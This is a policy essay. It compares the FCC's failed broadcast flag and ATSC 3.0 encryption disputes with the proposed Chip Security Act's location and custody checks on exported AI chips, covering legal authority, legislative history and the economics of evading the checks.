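The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and courts then decide the limits of that discretion.

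The end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken the broadcast flag ruling, because the FCC lost even under that more generous doctrine. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency earns deference only when it acts within delegated authority, and added that its judgment would be the same at either step of *Chevron*. In 2013, the Supreme Court undercut the idea of a separate threshold test when it held in *City of Arlington v. FCC* that *Chevron* also applied to an agency's interpretation of the limits of its own jurisdiction. The flag would still have failed, since the D.C. Circuit had called the FCC's interpretation "completely implausible". An agency with a similarly thin statutory basis would find it harder to defend a hardware-control mandate today.

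### Congress did not restore the flag

After the ruling, the studios needed a statute authorizing the flag, and a House subcommittee considered draft legislation in November 2005. In 2006 Ted Stevens, who had co-sponsored the CBDTPA and now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, included authority for the flag in a large telecommunications bill. The committee approved the bill in June, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of the year.

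A dispute over net neutrality did much to stall the bill, which also dealt with cable franchising and other contested subjects, so its failure was not a clear vote against the flag. But Congress evidently did not consider the flag important enough to pass by itself.

The rules stayed on the books without effect until August 2011, when the FCC removed them along with more than 80 other obsolete media regulations.

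### Did valuable programmes leave broadcast television?

The flag's failure is a rough test of the prediction behind it. The FCC concluded in 2003 that, without protection, studios would be reluctant to supply high-quality digital programmes to broadcasters and would send them to pay television instead. It expected that free television would then deteriorate and the move to digital broadcasting would lose something "necessary" to its success.

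The switch to digital television went ahead without the flag. Full-power stations ended analog broadcasts in June 2009, and the networks kept showing popular series and major sporting events, including the Super Bowl, in high definition.

This was true even though the technical threat did appear. The MPAA had told the FCC that within a few years people might be able to download a high-definition film in less time than it took to watch. High-definition television takes up 8.5 gigabytes an hour, so downloading it as fast as one watches it requires a connection of about 19 megabits per second. Many homes now have connections several times faster, and better compression has made the files smaller. The MPAA was broadly right about the technology, though the change took longer than "a few years".

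Many expensive dramas later went to cable and streaming services, which resembles what the FCC predicted, but the fear of unprotected broadcasts is a weak explanation for the shift. Those services also collect subscriptions, and they can make programmes for smaller audiences than an advertiser-funded network needs. People copy their programmes too, despite encryption.

The flag might have kept a few more programmes on free television, but nobody can test this because no comparable American networks operated under it in the same years. The evidence counts heavily against the FCC's stronger claim that broadcasters needed the flag to get valuable programmes at all.

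### Encryption in ATSC 3.0

Broadcasters have since turned to encryption, the method the FCC rejected in 2003. They are encrypting signals in ATSC 3.0, also called NextGen TV, a newer broadcast standard that most existing sets cannot receive. The FCC authorised voluntary use of the standard in 2017, but it requires most stations that adopt it to keep showing their main channel in the older standard, ATSC 1.0, as well. By October 2025, according to the FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025), stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in more than 90 markets, which include over 70 per cent of the population.

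Encryption does not need a mandate to control hardware, because a receiver without the key cannot show the programme. A new standard also avoids most of the FCC's earlier objection that encryption would make existing receivers useless, since viewers need new equipment anyway.

The FCC had refused to let the studios control approvals under the flag, but a private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), now sets the terms on which manufacturers can decrypt programmes. Its founders are ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and Pearl TV, a group of large station owners. A3SA argues that encryption prevents piracy and gives viewers the same security as internet streaming.

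The best-known device affected by encryption is the HDHomeRun, a box that sends television from an aerial to other devices in the home. SiliconDust released it in October 2020 as the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market, and it became the best-selling one. It cannot decrypt protected channels, so people who already owned one lost programmes when stations turned on encryption. Pearl TV said that the box used a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, which the FCC regards as a security threat, and that it lacked a required licence. SiliconDust replied that A3SA had invented the requirements seven months after SiliconDust had completed certification of several devices to play the programmes. The FCC did not say who was right, but acknowledged "widespread consumer frustration" after thousands of people objected to encryption.

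A3SA's rules let viewers make unlimited copies, keep them indefinitely, skip advertisements and use analog outputs at full resolution. But these terms apply only while a station also broadcasts the programme in ATSC 1.0, and in October 2025 the FCC proposed to stop requiring stations to do so. It asked whether it should make similar rules binding in all cases, and whether it had the power to. In 2013 the Washington appeals court struck down comparable rules for satellite television because the FCC lacked the authority to impose them.

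The FCC's authority over tuners is also in question. The National Association of Broadcasters wants the FCC to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every new television, and argues that the 1962 act allows it to do so. The 2003 ruling on digital tuners supports that view. Manufacturers oppose a mandate. Their trade association found that comparable sets cost an average of $600 with the tuner and $520 without it, excluding the most expensive models.

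A tuner alone could not show encrypted channels, so the FCC asked whether a set "adequately" receives a channel it cannot decrypt. If not, a tuner mandate might also have to cover decryption, and manufacturers would need A3SA's approval to comply with federal law. Consumer groups warned that this would give a private entity control over broadcast reception.

The FCC may have a stronger legal case for regulating the stations instead. They hold FCC licences and encrypt programmes before transmission, so the reasoning in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* does not obviously protect them. Consumer groups also argue that an encrypted service may not count as "broadcasting", which the Communications Act defines as communication intended for the public. In 2017 the FCC said that viewers must be able to decode a free channel without special equipment supplied and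 programmed by the broadcaster.

In 2026 the dispute spread to emergency alerts. A3SA blamed reported problems with alerts on how two devices had implemented DRM (Winslow 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*). In October SiliconDust pressed for stations to turn off encryption during a nationwide test of the alert system (Kurz 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). The AWARN Alliance, an emergency-alerting group, called the request "inappropriate". *Silicondust* (Radio & Television Business Report 2026) reported that three services had turned off encryption for the test but that, according to SiliconDust, most had not.

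The FCC has not settled any of this. In August, observers expected a final order by the end of the year. But on 2 December the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that it was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and was also considering other uses of the spectrum (Tayloe and Daneman 2026, *Carr*). At the same event, an executive at the station owner Gray said that manufacturers would be reluctant to commit to ATSC 3.0 equipment until the FCC set a date for ending ATSC 1.0.

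## How far the comparison with AI chip controls holds

The main American proposal to mandate hardware controls in AI chips is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill meant to catch chips that smugglers divert to China and other restricted countries. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Its sponsors are asking Congress for authority first, which the FCC did not do with the broadcast flag. None of the bill's prominent supporters or opponents seems to have compared it with the flag or the Hollings bills, so the comparison is based on the legal texts.

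### What the bill would require

The newest public text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026. It covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that are already under export controls and are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and network switches.

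The duty applies when somebody exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt. The Secretary of Commerce must require a mechanism that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Any of these could qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, where an American company or its subsidiary keeps secure control of them;
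- location checks through a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- another method that gives the Secretary "significant confidence".

The Secretary may require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. The amendment neither requires nor forbids hardware changes, kill switches or geofences (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area).

If the President signed this text on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have to report on suitable mechanisms by 30 July, propose a rule by 28 September and issue the final rule by 1 January 2028. A study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year after that, and the department could take two more years to require them. The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips when a mechanism fails to confirm their location or custody.

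### How a location check works

Location verification checks where an exported AI chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. In the version the bill calls "ping-based", a server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the server measures t seconds between sending the number and receiving the reply, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light.

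If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Malaysia after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow, and a fast one is good evidence only if the key has stayed inside the right chip.

DTCP's 7-millisecond limit on flagged programmes worked the same way. But a DTCP device that got a late reply would not send the programme. A chip that fails a location check keeps computing, and somebody has to act on the evidence the check produces.

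### How the text changed

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the mechanism | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether a chip has been diverted | Show whether a chip has been diverted |
| Audits listed as acceptable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
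| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the Secretary |
| Stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the Secretary | Left to the Secretary |

The original definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical security but gave no examples. The main change came in a House draft of 15 July 2025, which required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, and listed audits and company certifications as acceptable. The sponsors also removed two subjects from the planned study of stronger measures: checking what a chip is computing, and altering how a smuggled chip works. Either would have brought the bill much closer to the copy-protection mandates. The August version, the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025),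 kept these changes.

Rehman (2026) objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the deadlines had become too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted clauses support both points.

Some supporters still describe the bill as if it required a function in every chip. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco said that exported chips would have to carry location-verification mechanisms. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could accept in-person inspections instead.

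### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include it and two other chip measures. But Democrats opposed starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, and BillTrack50 records that the motion to take it up was withdrawn on 23 July. The House had passed its own defence bill the day before, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

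House and Senate leaders later agreed to put the three chip measures in a joint defence package. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package, and its final wording could differ from the June text.

This is already further than the CBDTPA got. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but that doesn't guarantee any one provision a place in it. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The current administration may also not want new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions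 are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

### The comparison as an argument

The case for treating the copy-protection mandates as precedents has four premises:

1. The mandate makes manufacturers build a function into their products.
2. The function serves someone other than the buyer.
3. The buyer physically holds the equipment and so has a chance to defeat the function.
4. An official writes part of the standard after Congress has voted.

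If all four hold, a chip mandate should run into similar trouble, with manufacturers resisting it, some owners defeating it, and nobody able to judge its cost when Congress votes.

The first premise was true of the May 2025 bill, but whether it is true of the June text depends on the Commerce Department. If the department accepts audits, manufacturers don't have to build anything in. If it insists on location checks, they must supply software or firmware, and the bill becomes a full hardware-control mandate. Nvidia is already moving towards tracking, which may make the department's choice less important. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

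The film studios' complaint about relying on contracts applies here too: Nvidia's terms do not bind other chip designers, and Nvidia can change them.

The second premise mostly holds. The check serves the American government, though it may also give an honest owner a better inventory. Supporters also say that proof of location would let the government approve more exports. The June text calls for the Secretary to recommend such flexibility but doesn't guarantee it, so a buyer would accept the check without knowing whether export rules will loosen.

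The third premise, about physical possession, holds best for independent foreign companies that own their servers. They can isolate the servers or tamper with them, and they are also the hardest to audit. The premise holds less well when an American cloud company runs a data centre abroad, because that company holds the chips and its foreign customers only rent their use. The attestation option is designed for that case.

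The fourth premise holds, but the discretion is narrower than under the CBDTPA. The first rule must use techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law and be consistent with the department's own report to Congress.

A failure is also easier to notice under the chip mandate than under the FCC's rule. Removing the flag from a programme was enough to defeat the FCC's rule, but a chip that stops responding is suspicious. This advantage depends on someone being told that the chip has stopped responding, and the June text made the reporting duty optional.

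It also depends on having enough people to investigate. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would create work for ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. If a million chips were under location checks and 1 per cent failed to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, each of those employees would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate that month. Exporters would have to resolve most of these before they reached the government.

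### Manufacturers, buyers and the export trigger

The Chip Security Act targets a small number of companies that design data-centre chips, a much narrower group than the CBDTPA targeted. It exempts firms that only fabricate chips to someone else's design. Regulators can deal with so few companies directly, and the Act clearly doesn't cover devices such as hearing aids.

The price of the product matters too. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy brief, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. A check that cost $100 would add less than 0.3 per cent to that price, whereas Eisner's 80-cent component would have gone into cheap consumer goods. But a high price also gives smugglers more reason to pay for a way around the check.

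Data-centre owners are easier to regulate than households. They buy in bulk, sign contracts and often employ compliance staff, and an inspector can count their chips without entering anyone's home. But they have legitimate worries about secrecy, because a record of where chips are and who uses them would interest competitors and hostile governments.

The export trigger removes another source of opposition, because American customers would face no new obligations. But it creates a problem that the flag did not have, because a foreign data centre may be able to buy chips from a supplier outside American control, whereas an American viewer could not lawfully choose a new television without flag detection. If enough data centres bought elsewhere, American firms would lose sales and the government would have fewer chips to track.

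That risk seems limited for now. The advocacy brief puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year and Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone at 1.8 million. Those figures will soon be out of date as Chinese production grows. The June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with foreign competition. Those findings would be hard to make, and many customers might already have left by the time the Secretary could make them.

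### A security coalition and its opponents

Copyright owners asked Congress to restrict many industries for the benefit of a few, whereas supporters of the Chip Security Act argue from national security, which appeals to both parties. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort in the Senate. Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for a harder line on China, endorsed the bill, arguing that the United States and China are in an AI arms race.

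People are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December. Unlike the case for the Hollings bills, the case for acting against this smuggling does not depend on an economic forecast.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarised an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and said Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, but the company's later decision to require tracking software makes his account more credible.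 The objection that the mandates are untested is stronger than the objection that they may be infeasible, because software that works for cooperative customers may not work against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

Nvidia has publicly objected on grounds of security and trust. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. He compared them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the American government a way to decrypt messages. The June text addresses part of this objection. It does not direct anyone to require a kill switch, and it requires the Secretary to prioritize cybersecurity when developing stronger mechanisms. But a location check still adds code that an attacker could target, and whoever holds the location records must protect them.

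Foreign customers may not find the distinction between a location check and a backdoor reassuring. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, before any mandate existed. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing's objection is weak evidence about the merits of the bill, which is aimed at smuggling into China. The views of buyers in places such as the Gulf and South-East Asia matter more, because the checks would apply to their chips.

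Opponents of chip controls also have allies close to Congress. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged legislators to keep such controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. The industry defeated a chip measure a year ago, so the security argument does not guarantee that controls will pass.

### What each evasion costs

Suppose exporters ship 10,000 chips under the mandate and 1 per cent get past the check. Smugglers gain 100 chips, worth about $3.6 million to $5 million at the prices implied above, but they cannot copy them to make more. If a better check cuts the rate to 0.1 per cent, the loss falls to ten chips. The same improvement would hardly have protected a popular television programme, because a single leaked copy could be reproduced and shared widely.

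This is the most important difference between the two cases. A "speed bump" was a poor defence for programmes but could be a useful one for chips. Chips cannot be copied, so every one it stops reduces the total that reaches a smuggler's customers. Losses may still come in large batches, because smugglers move whole servers and shipments. A buyer who gathers enough smuggled chips to train a powerful AI model could also copy that model freely.

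The exception is a flaw that disables the check on every chip of a model. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that let smugglers take half of the 10,000 chips, it would add 250 chips to the expected loss, more than twice as many as individual evasions add. Manufacturers may be able to repair a software flaw with an update, but owners who want to exploit the flaw have no reason to install it. A flaw that let chips send false responses might also go unnoticed for a long time, whereas one that only made them stop responding would at least be noticeable.

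This exception is more serious because of who is likely to evade the controls. Chip smugglers include commercial traders, but some of their customers, unlike the ordinary users the FCC had in mind, may have the backing of a state with its own chip engineers. If an evader spends $10 million on a method that works on 100 chips, the cost is $100,000 per chip, which is more than the chips are worth. If the method works on 10,000 chips, the cost falls to $1,000 each, far less than they are worth.

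The June text doesn't set a minimum standard for resisting attack. It does require the later study to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale, which is a better measure than whether an ordinary user could defeat it. The Commerce Department would not have to produce that estimate until a year after the first mechanisms became mandatory.

### Whether the Commerce Department could act alone

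The Commerce Department has stronger legal authority than the FCC had for the broadcast flag. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require licences for exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, attach conditions to those licences, and require measures to ensure compliance. Its authority therefore continues after a chip leaves the United States.

The department could probably require location verification as a condition of a licence without a new law. When the Congressional Budget Office estimated the bill's costs, it reasoned that exporters of advanced AI chips already need licences and have no presumption of approval, so new licence conditions would not count as "mandates" under the law that governs such estimates. The office thus treated the bill as an extension of existing licensing, though its budgetary classification does not settle the legal question.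 If an export needed no licence, the department would first have to require one.

A challenger would also face a procedural obstacle that the libraries did not. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute under which courts usually review agency action, and the June text extends that exemption to the chip rules. Courts can still stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers. In 2022 the Washington appeals court, which had struck down the flag, considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the 2018 act for itself, but the act's broad language on licence conditions would still help the department.

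Opponents could argue, as the court reasoned about the 1962 television act, that Congress would not need to grant this power if the department already had it. A clause in the June text intended to preserve the Secretary's other enforcement powers weakens that argument.

The bill's main legal effect would be to require the Commerce Department to do what it already has the power to do. The department can act quickly when it wants to. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that it tightened AI chip controls in November 2026 through an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. But the department can also withdraw its rules. In May 2025 it abandoned the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips two days before companies had to comply. A statute would make location or custody checks harder to abandon,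 and would require the administration to impose them even though its Treasury Secretary thinks the present restrictions are enough.

A rule for chips sold and used inside the United States would be much harder to defend. Domestic sales between American companies are not normally exports, and the power to require compliance with export controls does not obviously include the power to dictate how products for the home market are designed. The Commerce Department would probably need a new statute to do that, just as the FCC needed one for the broadcast flag.
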